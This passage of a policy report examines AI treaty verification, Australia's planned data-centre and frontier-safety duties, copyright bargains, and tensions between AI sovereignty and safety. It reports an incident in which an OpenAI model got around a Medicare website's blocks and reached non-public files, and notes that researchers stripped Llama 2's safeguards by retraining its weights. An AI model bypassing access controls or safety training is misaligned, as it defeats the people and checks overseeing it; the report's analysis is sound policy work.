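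The precedents suggest that participation matters more than neutrality. Sweden was non-aligned during the Cold War, which probably made its leadership easier for Moscow to accept. Australia does not have that advantage. Britain and Norway belonged to the same alliance and had to pretend to distrust each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each superpower took its own measurements and did not need a neutral party.

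An Australian trial would persuade Beijing only if Chinese engineers attacked the equipment themselves. Australia could publish the design, and a Chinese laboratory could build a copy, try to defeat it and compare its results with Australia's. The engineers would then not need access to a data centre in Queensland, which Anthropic and Washington would almost certainly refuse. Scientists have shown some interest. Chinese and Western academics have discussed verification as a possible area of cooperation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a scientists' statement that urged Britain, China and other countries to fund independent research on it. It is much less clear whether the Chinese government would take part.

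### How the results could reach other governments

The most developed channel is a network of government AI institutes set up in 2024, which does not include China. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

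The network's members already repeat one another's work, as treaty evidence requires. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, on testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, which covers automated tests of language models. Both projects study what a model can do, and neither checks what a data centre has been running.

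The network has moved towards measurement in general, and in December 2025 it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members could treat data-centre monitoring as a measurement problem and add it to their work. The United States would have a say, however, and its institute promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency.

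Australia and Britain also have a direct agreement. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published on 25 May, lists three aims for the two countries' institutes: to share information about AI capabilities, risks and testing, to carry out joint research on measuring and managing risks, and to support the international network. The overview does not mention treaties or the verification of data centres, but the aim of joint research seems broad enough to include a trial.

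Britain has made similar arrangements with two other middle powers. Its partnership with Canada, renewed in October, covers information on frontier risks, coordinated model tests and technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November, Britain signed a statement of intent with Norway to explore joint AI testing and secure hosting for public services (Teige, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*, 2026). Treaty verification is not a main subject of either announcement, though Britain and Norway have more experience of working together on it than almost any other pair of countries.

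United Nations bodies have the advantage of including China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has published its brief on verifying frontier AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, records that Robert Trager of Oxford raised verification as one response to AI agents that operate across borders. These bodies can spread knowledge of verification methods and give rivals a place to discuss them, but they have not yet organised a trial.

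Two meetings in 2027 could draw more attention to the subject. One is the AI summit in Geneva. Milton has proposed putting verification on its agenda, but this appears to be only a proposal so far. The other is the G20 summit under Britain's presidency, since the group includes both superpowers and Australia. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and says it will need the support of the United States and China.

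No agreement between institutes yet covers treaty verification. Australia could start with Britain under the existing memorandum and then ask another member of the network to repeat the tests. Singapore would be a good choice. It has already helped lead joint exercises, and because it is outside the Five Eyes, its confirmation would probably count for more in Beijing than Canada's.

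## Whether a host can set safety conditions and keep the investment

Joint trials with Britain or Singapore would need a company willing to let engineers into its data centre. Australia has spent 2026 deciding what it can demand from such companies. In December 2025 its government preferred voluntary guidance on AI. By November 2026 it was promising mandatory safety duties and a regulator to enforce them, while still trying to attract some of the world's largest data centres.

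### From guardrails to standards

Australia first attempted binding rules in 2024, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, opposed mandatory guardrails in August 2025, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). It preferred existing laws that apply to every technology and worried that new ones would discourage innovation. The government shelved the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 favoured voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

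In March 2026 the Australian government published non-binding expectations for companies that build large data centres. Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports that legislation will replace them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the change in a speech on 15 July. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes him warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". A new Office of AI opened in his department the same day to design the Australian Standards for AI, which the government plans to put to Parliament early in 2027.

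The July plan barely addressed frontier safety. The five "AI safety priorities" that ministers released on 20 July included privacy, workplaces and shops that use surveillance to set prices. The September consultation added safety arrangements for frontier models, including reports of "rogue AI" incidents. The journalist Cam Wilson (cmwlsn, 2026) was pleasantly surprised, because experts had been asking for such rules and the government had barely raised them.

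An incident in Australia then made the subject urgent. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files, but obtained no personal details. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI reported the incident. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced safety duties for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The duties will be in the same legislation as the data centre rules (Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*).

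Two weeks later a parliamentary committee published more than 40 recommendations of its own, ranging from copyright payments to a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also supports frontier training in Australia.

### What the standards would require

The July release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, sets out most of the energy and water rules. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the safety duties from November.

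| Subject | Planned requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Underwrite new power supply, put as much into the grid as the site uses, pay all connection costs, and cut consumption when the grid needs it | Large data centres |
| Water | Use as little as possible and pay for any extra infrastructure | Large data centres |
| Copyright | Train on Australian works only with the creator's control, including over price | AI developers |
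| Safety | Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | Frontier AI companies |
| Safety | Manage serious risks from their models | Frontier AI companies |
| Safety | Allow independent evaluations | Frontier AI companies |
| Safety | Report incidents quickly | Frontier AI companies |
| Safety | Publish a safety and security framework | Frontier AI companies |
| Safety | Follow updated standards as the technology changes | Frontier AI companies |

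The energy rules are much more exact than the safety rules. A regulator can meter the electricity that a site takes from the grid and the electricity its owner puts back. The government has not yet defined "serious risk", "reportable incident" or "quickly", or set the penalties. It is also unclear whether a company would have to report an incident involving a model it had never released.

The safety duties apply to a company because it operates in Australia, whether or not it has a data centre there. OpenAI would have to report another Medicare incident even if the model had been running in Texas. But none of the six duties lets officials check what a data centre is computing. In its July release, the government promised to streamline "verifying compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements", so it has accepted that somebody will have to check, but it has not explained how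 anyone would do so for safety.

The government says that strong safeguards will help attract investors. Its July statement called safety and innovation "complementary goals", according to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*. That may be true of hospitals and banks deciding whether to use AI, since they want to know that somebody has tested it. It is less obviously true of a developer choosing where to put a training cluster, whose customers will mostly live in other countries.

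### Why copyright comes first

AI companies mainly want the Australian government to change copyright law. Australia has no general fair use defence and no text and data mining exception, which would let anyone copy works to analyse them by computer. Pinsent Masons explains that a developer that trained a large model there could not be sure it was acting lawfully unless it had permission from the owners of the works.

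Egan told Walker that the companies will not accept the obvious solution, paying for licences, because of its effect in the United States. American courts have mostly accepted AI training as fair use. One factor they consider is whether the training damages a market for licences. If a developer bought licences in Australia, an American court could treat this as proof that such a market exists, and the developer might then owe money for all its earlier training. Australian law also protects foreign works, so the licences would have to cover material from around the world.

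Walker raised the cynical view that a company worth perhaps $2 trillion can afford licences and may be using Australia as a pawn in its American court cases. Neither he nor Egan had seen anyone calculate how large the liability would be. Egan's impression from the previous six months was that the companies cared much more about the word "licence" than about the price. They would probably pay into a fund for artists if the payments were kept outside copyright law.

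She also thinks copyright could become a problem for inference. As she understands it (she is not a lawyer), the law allows temporary copies that are part of a technical process, but not when making the original copy in Australia would have infringed copyright. An AI assistant that remembers a user's documents between sessions may also keep copies for too long to qualify. If she is right, a country could not avoid the issue by hosting only inference.

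### Three bargains

The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* describes a two-part proposal by Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, to get around the red line. A company that trained AI in Australia would get a permit, with legal certainty that copyright did not restrict the training and government help to connect to power sooner. It would pay a fee to the treasury, let Australian rights holders opt out, comply with the data centre expectations and meet "other conditions of national interest". A separate public fund, modelled on the scheme that compensates authors whose books are in public libraries, would pay creators. Because the company would pay the government and the government would pay creators, nobody would buy a licence, though American courts have not yet had to decide whether such an arrangement counts as licensing.

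The permit has a political weakness. An opt-out would let a novelist keep her books out of the training data but not set a price for including them. Albanese has promised creators control over the price of their work and called anything less theft.

For safety, a permit is better than a copyright exception because it can expire, and the government can add conditions when renewing it. An exception applies to everybody, and once Parliament has passed it the government has nothing left to withhold. The permit's "national interest" conditions could include incident reports, inspections or monitoring equipment, though The Strategist's outline of the scheme does not mention any of these.

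The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, would trade training sites for assured access to American models and limit the AI Safety Institute to national security testing. Ministers gave the institute a broader job. Ayres and Charlton say in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it exists to evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The Medicare incident is a good argument for the broader job. No foreign adversary was involved, and the model was doing ordinary research when it went somewhere it should not have. An institute that looked only for threats from hostile states might have considered the case outside its remit.

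Egan's bargain has the most demanding safety terms. In addition to access for Australians, she wants incident reports, a role in testing models and information about unreleased models. She would start with these and refine the terms as officials learned more, though she said she had not thought very deeply about the details.

The November announcement has changed Egan's proposal, because the government now plans to obtain incident reports and independent evaluations by law. Unlike a contract with one developer, a law covers every frontier company in the market and does not end when a lease does. Egan doubts this approach because Australia's market is small, so a company that disliked the rules could stop selling there. A contract could also give Australia more access to a laboratory than a general law probably will. Australia would still need something to trade for information about internal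 models and regular contact with the leading researchers.

### Testing the leverage

Egan had heard that Australia could realistically have aimed for 20 to 30 per cent of the world's computing power, but she stressed that this was someone else's rough calculation. Walker assumed that the world would have at least 100 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, with at least 50 of them in the United States. On that assumption, he calculated that Australia would need 20 to 30 gigawatts for that share, or 40 to 60 per cent of all capacity outside the United States.

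By his figures, Australia now has about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, including ordinary data centres that do no AI work. To reach the target, it would have to expand this capacity 13- to 20-fold by 2030, roughly doubling it every year. Anthropic's planned 2.16-gigawatt campus near Brisbane would supply about 2 per cent of the world total. Australia would need nine to fourteen campuses of that size, and in early December even the Western Downs project did not have final approval.

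Walker thought the target seemed almost unachievable. Egan called the objection fair and offered another measure, saying it would be very good for Australia to host half of one leading company's training compute. According to estimates Walker cites, OpenAI expects to have about six gigawatts for training in 2027. Half of that, three gigawatts, is about 1.4 campuses the size of the one near Brisbane. Building that much would be a huge project, but a country could plausibly finish it.

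A country with a fifth of the world's AI computing would matter to every developer and to the US government. With the smaller target, half of OpenAI's training, it would matter greatly to OpenAI but very little to Google. It would then depend on OpenAI to argue its case to the US government, which cut off foreign users in June 2026 despite Anthropic's objections.

A campus's share of its tenant's training capacity also shrinks if the tenant expands faster elsewhere. Suppose the Brisbane campus were complete in 2027 and its tenant had six gigawatts for training, as OpenAI expects to have. If the campus were used only for training, it would provide 36 per cent of that capacity. If the company then doubled its training capacity every year, the share would fall to 9 per cent by 2029 unless the campus grew as well. In reality, construction is not expected to begin until 2027. A host would have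 to keep approving expansions to stay as important to the company, although each approval would give it another chance to ask for something in return.

Walker contrasted this with the Netherlands' position through ASML and with Taiwan, which makes at least 80 per cent of advanced chips. Egan replied that Australia does not need a monopoly if a company has chosen it as its second home for training, because a developer cannot easily replace so much power and equipment in one place. She added that how much computing a country needs depends on what it wants to ask for, since a country that hosts more can demand more before companies leave.

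That last point is the most useful for safety policy. Australia would need enormous leverage to make Washington guarantee Australians permanent access to the best models, and perhaps no amount would be enough. It would need much less to get incident reports from the company, which loses little by agreeing.

### Rival hosts and a closing window

Walker compares possible hosts on whether a company may train models there and how quickly it can build. Texas does well on both, while Australia does badly. Canada is a little faster to build in than Australia, but it would also need to change its copyright law.

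Egan considers Japan a likely choice if Australia does not act soon. Japan already has a text and data mining exception, and Egan had heard that it was about to restart nuclear reactors that could supply up to 11 gigawatts. But it has less space than Australia, and a foreign company would have to hire more local staff to deal with permits. It also does not belong to the Five Eyes, whose members Washington trusts most with sensitive discoveries about AI.

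A developer's fourth option is to move more of its inference abroad and use the capacity this frees to train at home, which limits what any of these countries can ask for. It would consider training abroad mainly because power is scarce in the United States and some places there have stopped approving data centres. If those obstacles eased, every host would lose bargaining power.

The competition is mostly over speed and copyright, and safety rules play little part. Neither Egan nor Walker named a developer that had rejected a country because of testing or reporting duties. This is weak evidence, because almost no country has had such duties for long enough to deter anyone. But it suggests that a government worried about losing investment should look first at how long its approvals take.

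In August, Egan thought Australia had "a month or months, rather than a year" to make a clear commitment on copyright. If Canada moved first, she said, Australia's power to ask for anything in return would fade. More than three months later, the government was still ruling out a text and data mining exception, and its bill was not due until 2027. By her estimate, time may already be running out. Yet the Western Downs Digital Park, which Anthropic backs, was still going through the approval process in late November, two weeks after Albanese announced the safety duties. This does not show that Anthropic is happy with the duties, since it may be waiting to read the bill or may plan to use the site for inference.

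### After the site is built

A host gains bargaining power once a developer has paid for substations, transmission lines and perhaps several gigawatts of new generation that it cannot move. Egan says that a developer with five gigawatts of energy investment in one place will find it hard to relocate.

This argument is a good reply to the fear that Australia has only one chance to bargain, but it works less well as a plan. The company can still let a site decline by installing its next chips elsewhere. A government that imposed harsh terms on a captive tenant would also deter the next one. Most importantly, developers can foresee this. Before spending billions of dollars, a careful company would ask for a promise that the rules would not change, and a government eager for the investment might give one.

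A promise to freeze the rules for the life of a lease could do more harm to safety than a weak rule. Nobody knows what a regulator will need to see in a training cluster in 2032, so the last of the six planned duties, to follow updated standards as the technology changes, is one of the most valuable. A government that made such a promise would lose the benefit of that duty. A fair compromise might guarantee the company a notice period and a say in new technical requirements, while leaving the government free to introduce them.

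### Retaliation from Washington

If Washington restricted a new model to Americans and Australia responded by shutting the developer out of its data centre, the US government might retaliate. Egan and Walker both take this danger seriously. The US could impose tariffs, or put pressure on Australia over the submarines and intelligence it gets from the alliance.

Egan proposes using the leverage softly, which reduces the danger but also weakens the contract. A penalty that Australia would be afraid to enforce would do little when Washington causes the breach. It would still help when the company was to blame, for example if it gave Australian users lower priority because computing power was short.

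The risk of retaliation depends heavily on the condition. An access guarantee with a penalty leads directly to a confrontation because it punishes an American company for obeying its own government. Requiring incident reports and audits does not create that conflict. The accord that the White House announced with six companies in September calls for audits by outside evaluators, so American officials would find it awkward to call such audits hostile when an ally asks for them.

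The US government did, for a time, ask developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a similar request affecting Australia is possible. If Australian law required independent evaluations, a company could then have to either break that law or defy the American request. The Australian government could reduce this risk by accepting tests already done by a trusted American or British body and using its own evaluators only for questions those tests did not cover.

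Australia may face some pressure whatever it does about safety. President Trump's pledge in November to tax American companies that build data centres overseas was aimed at the investment itself. If the tax becomes law, Australia will have to compete harder on cost, and officials will probably hear objections to every extra condition.

### What a verification duty would cost

There is no direct evidence on how expensive companies would consider verification. The government has published no estimate of what even the six safety duties would cost, according to EconoTimes. No country appears to have made technical verification a condition of hosting a frontier data centre, so nobody has seen a developer accept or refuse it.

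As a rough illustration, equipping a site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost a company $3 billion. If monitoring equipment slowed the chips by 1 per cent, the company would lose about $30 million of computing over their working lives. If the chips last three to six years, each month they sit idle costs roughly $40 million to $80 million. A one-month delay while inspectors approved the equipment would therefore cost more than the slowdown. The salaries of a small inspection team would be small compared with either figure.

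This fits Egan's view that developers care much more about speed than about price. A verification duty would probably cost a company little if the company knew about it before finishing the design and the regulator had to approve the equipment by a fixed date. The same duty could be very expensive if it was imposed late or let an official delay the opening indefinitely. It would also likely cost much less than the energy rules, under which a company agrees to fund as much electricity as a gigawatt campus consumes.

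It is harder to estimate what developers would lose by giving up secrecy. A list of chips and a monthly total for training and inference would reveal little that a developer's rivals could not already guess. A duty to make model weights available, even inside a secure facility, would give others access to the most valuable thing the company owns. Developers might accept the first requirement and fight the second. They would also worry about precedent. Egan thinks that, in return for a safe place to train, companies might make concessions to a single country that they would never offer to the whole world. But other hosts would quickly ask for whatever Australia got, so a company would have to consider the effect of the same terms at all its sites.

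The nearest real case is in the Gulf, where G42 and Humain accepted American security and reporting requirements to buy chips. They had no other source of the best hardware. This shows that operators will accept regular reporting when a government controls something they cannot get elsewhere. Australia's sites are easier to replace than Nvidia's chips, so Australia should expect operators to accept less.

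Counting chips and reporting how a site divides its work between training and inference appears to cost little, and is unlikely to decide where a company builds. Continuous monitoring that required access to weights might be costly. The government could start to find out before the bill reaches Parliament by publishing a draft duty and asking each developer which parts it would refuse and what the rest would cost. Companies would have reason to exaggerate, but they would have to commit to figures that engineers could check in a trial.

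## Where sovereignty policy and safety policy conflict

Counting chips would put little burden on a developer, so a host country can probably require it without losing the investment. Other parts of a sovereignty programme are harder to combine with safety. A government that wants to inspect an American company's data centre may also be funding a national model, supporting open models that anyone can alter, and building military AI that it wants to keep secret from foreigners.

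In June 2026, the Government of Canada published *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, better known as "AI for All". Ministers worry that another government could cut off the computing services that Canadian firms and agencies rely on. They plan to build a public supercomputer, help private partners build large data centres, and support Canada's own foundation models, the general models that developers adapt to many tasks. They will also spend C$50 million on expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

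Canada's strategy treats safety mainly as a way to win public trust, so that more Canadians will use AI. It promises new laws on privacy and online harm, and cooperation with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats, but it does not propose requiring those companies to test their models or report incidents. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect general AI regulation, because the government's priority was commercialisation. Canada has a voluntary code, but the expert gave it little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

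### National frontier models

Stauffacher, writing for ICT4Peace, traces much of the conflict to capability sovereignty. He argues that the ambition to train frontier-class models at home creates competition that can "erode a country's incentive to accept external safety constraints". He sees national control of data centres as mainly a matter of resilience, and therefore largely compatible with international coordination.

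A national AI project can make limits on AI development harder to agree on. It adds a competitor for existing frontier developers and another set of model weights that could be stolen. It also gives the government a stake in the industry's success. Canada's new C$500 million growth fund, for example, will sometimes buy shares in AI companies, so the state could lose money if a treaty restricted them.

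In November 2023, when the EU's AI Act was close to agreement, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Support for these national champions complicated the negotiation, but the EU still adopted binding duties.

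South Korea fits Stauffacher's argument less easily. It supports national models such as A.X K1, yet Schwab and colleagues found that it was the only non-EU jurisdiction in their study to have written binding duties for model developers. But those duties are unlikely to affect its own project much. To count as high-performance under the law, a model must be trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, be state-of-the-art, and pose a severe risk. A.X K1 appears to have used at most 4% of that number of operations.

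Stauffacher's proposed treaty would spare national projects in the same way. It would bind only developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. He compares this to the banking rules that governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, which set common standards for banks large enough to endanger the global system and left the rest to national regulators. Schwab and colleagues place even Mistral's and Cohere's models below 10²⁶ operations. Capability sovereignty therefore conflicts with a treaty only if national projects reach the frontier or the limit is much lower, such as the 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft.

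Supporters of national capability can also argue that a country learns to judge advanced AI by building some. Canada points to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. It is developing systems meant to be safe by design and to oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy. LawZero adds safety research without adding a commercial rival, but it has not yet shown that its methods work on the most capable agents.

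Stauffacher's more reassuring claim, about infrastructure, needs some qualification. He accepts that it assumes data centres will stay civilian, identifiable and stable, and that recent wars have made this less certain. The size of the data centres also matters. Canada wants sites that can each grow to at least 100 megawatts. If a chip and its cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, one such site could run about 70,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about four days. A country that builds such a site for its hospitals and small firms could also use it to train a large model, and a rival state could not tell from outside which it was doing.

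Hosting another country's developer can also weaken a government's incentive to accept limits on training. If Australia came to rely on a training campus for tax revenue and influence in Washington, it would lose both under a cap on training. Infrastructure sovereignty is fairly compatible with safety when the chips serve users or ordinary research, but much less so when their value depends on training the next frontier model.

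### Open-weight models

Canada also wants open models, partly to protect its access to AI. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no foreign government can switch off a copy that a Canadian hospital already has. Canada promises to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI, and Stauffacher wants development banks to treat open models as public infrastructure. His main example is Switzerland's Apertus. Two universities published its weights, data and training method.

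But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 on the evening of the June order. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In 2023 a team linked to Palisade Research, an American safety organisation, removed the safeguards from a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without destroying its general abilities.

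The danger of an open model depends on what it can do, not on how far it trails the leader. Open models are usually defended as weaker than the best closed ones, and so of little use to criminals. That defence works for Apertus but will not hold indefinitely. If fast followers are about four months behind, as Walker estimated, one of them would have reached Fable 5's level by about October. If its developer published the weights, no government could then restrict who used the model.

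Governments could test each model before deciding whether to publish it. Stauffacher argues that safety rules should "follow what systems can do, not who built them", which would put open and closed models through the same tests. If a model proved too dangerous to publish, allied governments could still keep copies in a few secure data centres, which would protect them from losing access without giving the model to everyone. Canada's strategy does not require testing before publication for the open models it wants to support.

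### Restrictions that look like exclusion

A government that withholds a dangerous model from foreigners may be acting for safety, but the people it excludes mostly notice that they have lost access. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment on 17 June, five days after the order on Fable 5. The order drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but the reaction abroad was mainly about an American "kill switch". In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates about AI sovereignty focus on dependence and the power of foreign companies, and large-scale dangers such as engineered diseases seem remote.

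This reaction could make a treaty harder to reach. A government whose citizens have already lost access to a model on security grounds has reason to distrust the next security argument from Washington, even a sound one. Stauffacher thinks most nations will reject binding rules unless they also get access. His template is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined a ban on new nuclear weapons states with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. He warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

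The United States could offer assured access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. The Stanford memo lists several obstacles. Many governments do not trust American assurances, some have nothing the United States wants, and commitments about catastrophic risk mean little to a country more worried about jobs. Having something to offer is less of a problem for a host such as Australia, which has land and electricity.

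The US government could reduce the distrust by publishing its criteria for restricting a model, showing the evidence to allied safety institutes, and setting a date for review. A country denied access might still object, but it could judge whether the danger was real.

### Secrecy and inspection

Governments that want more control over AI usually want it for their armed forces too. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes military AI as a priority for Britain and says the new government has become more ambitious about it. Canada plans to favour "dual-use" projects, which have both civilian and military uses.

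Civilian AI laws often exempt military and national security uses. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's law has a similar exemption and leaves its definition to a presidential decree. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence from their study because many defence rules are unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

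A treaty could not work with an unlimited exemption for military computing. Inspectors could check every civilian chip in the country and still miss a training run at a large military site. A small exemption would be less dangerous, since 1,000 chips would need most of a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. States could therefore agree on a maximum amount of uninspected military computing, and inspectors could use managed access, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, to check that no site exceeded it. A 1,000-chip exemption would not work with the MIRI limit, which those chips could reach in a month.

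Military and civilian computing are harder to separate when armed forces rent space in commercial data centres, as the US military does from Amazon. A host country that allows military work at a commercial site will find it harder to open that site to foreign inspectors.

A government that inspects foreign systems should expect requests to inspect its own. If Canada required tests of Anthropic's models, the United States could demand the same access to Cohere's. Other states might ask to count the chips in Canada's public supercomputer. If Canada refused, its inspections would start to look like a way of helping Canadian companies.

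West Germany and other countries without nuclear weapons made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections in the 1960s. They feared that inspections would burden their civilian industries while American competitors did not face them. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept the same inspections at American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. The offers addressed much of the commercial complaint without exposing weapons work.

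Australia would risk little by accepting reciprocal inspection because it has no frontier developer to protect. Canada and South Korea have more secrets of their own, so they have a stronger reason to fund methods for checking a claim without exposing a model.

### Money and staff

Canada has committed more than C$2 billion to AI computing and plans another C$700 million to help smaller companies use AI computing. The C$50 million for its safety institute is about one-fortieth of the C$2 billion.

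The gap looks narrower in Britain. In 2025 the government committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, while the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. If the institute's funding stayed level for five years, the ratio of computing to institute funding would be about six to one. That ratio leaves out other sovereign AI spending, such as the government's Sovereign AI unit, which works like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026). Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years, but private companies are paying for most of the country's large data centres, so it has no comparable public programme.

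These ratios do not measure how seriously each government takes safety. The Canadian figure covers an expansion, the British one is a whole annual budget, and the periods differ. Chips also cost far more than people. At C$250,000 a year each, C$50 million would pay 40 people for five years, a large team for verification, which has fewer than 50 engineers by Fist's count. But none of the three institutes' totals shows how much, if anything, will go to verification. Safety researchers can also use public computers, so some of the computing budget may help them.

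National AI companies and safety institutes both need people who understand large training runs, and these people may be harder to find than money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, but they warn it not to overstretch its technical staff. A well-funded national developer would compete for the same people. In the longer term, sovereignty spending could ease the shortage by training more researchers. Canada, for example, plans to increase its publicly funded AI research chairs from 130 to nearly 200.

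### What governments have adopted

Laws show what a government is prepared to require more clearly than strategies, which can promise both safety and sovereignty. Schwab and colleagues searched the legal and policy texts of their twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026 for rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses or abilities, and serious incidents. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 were binding. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

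Governments have created testing bodies faster than they have made testing mandatory. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 allow organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Canada's strategy likewise expands the institute without giving it new powers over developers.

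The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the South Korean law as such a requirement. The detailed findings are probably right, because they cite a specific provision.

Few of the rules address the worst dangers. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. Just one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none concerns offensive hacking, and none takes effect at a defined level of capability. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

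The study did not test for causes, so it does not show that sovereignty policy explains all of this. Most jurisdictions gave the work to existing regulators, which already had power over local banks or websites but not over a developer in California. Some guidance also has more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study predates Australia's six planned safety duties, which would put Australia ahead of most of the group if Parliament passes them.

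### Where the two aims support each other

Britain's AI Security Institute has increased the country's influence through its safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that the government turn strengths like this into leverage, so that Washington and the developers have their own reasons to keep supplying Britain. It also recommends preparing for a loss of access.

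This influence is limited because the institute's access depends on American permission. When the White House asked developers in September to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them, the institute lost access for 17 days. The quick return of access suggests that the institute is useful to the Americans.

Testing AI for British customers would depend less on Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect some users, especially in critical infrastructure, to need "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can test models to a high standard. They want the institute to help set the requirements. Companies that test and check AI already provide about 12,500 jobs in Britain and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Their staff could help a hospital check an American model now, and some could later help verify a treaty.

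Middle powers have also started to combine safety work with sovereignty projects. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share models and computing infrastructure and to set common standards for evaluating AI. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share sensitive reports on AI security through Five Eyes channels and to explore staff exchanges. The Cabinet Office says that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, only three months after his government published a strategy to support national ones.

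Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help them. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that Britain and Canada are each too small to do enough alone.

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest area for middle powers to start cooperating in. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Each country already wants to protect its own power grid and hospitals, and Canada loses little by warning Britain about an attack. A limit on AI training is harder for a government to accept, because it may have to hold back a national developer, or give up investment from a foreign one, to prevent a disaster that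 might never happen.
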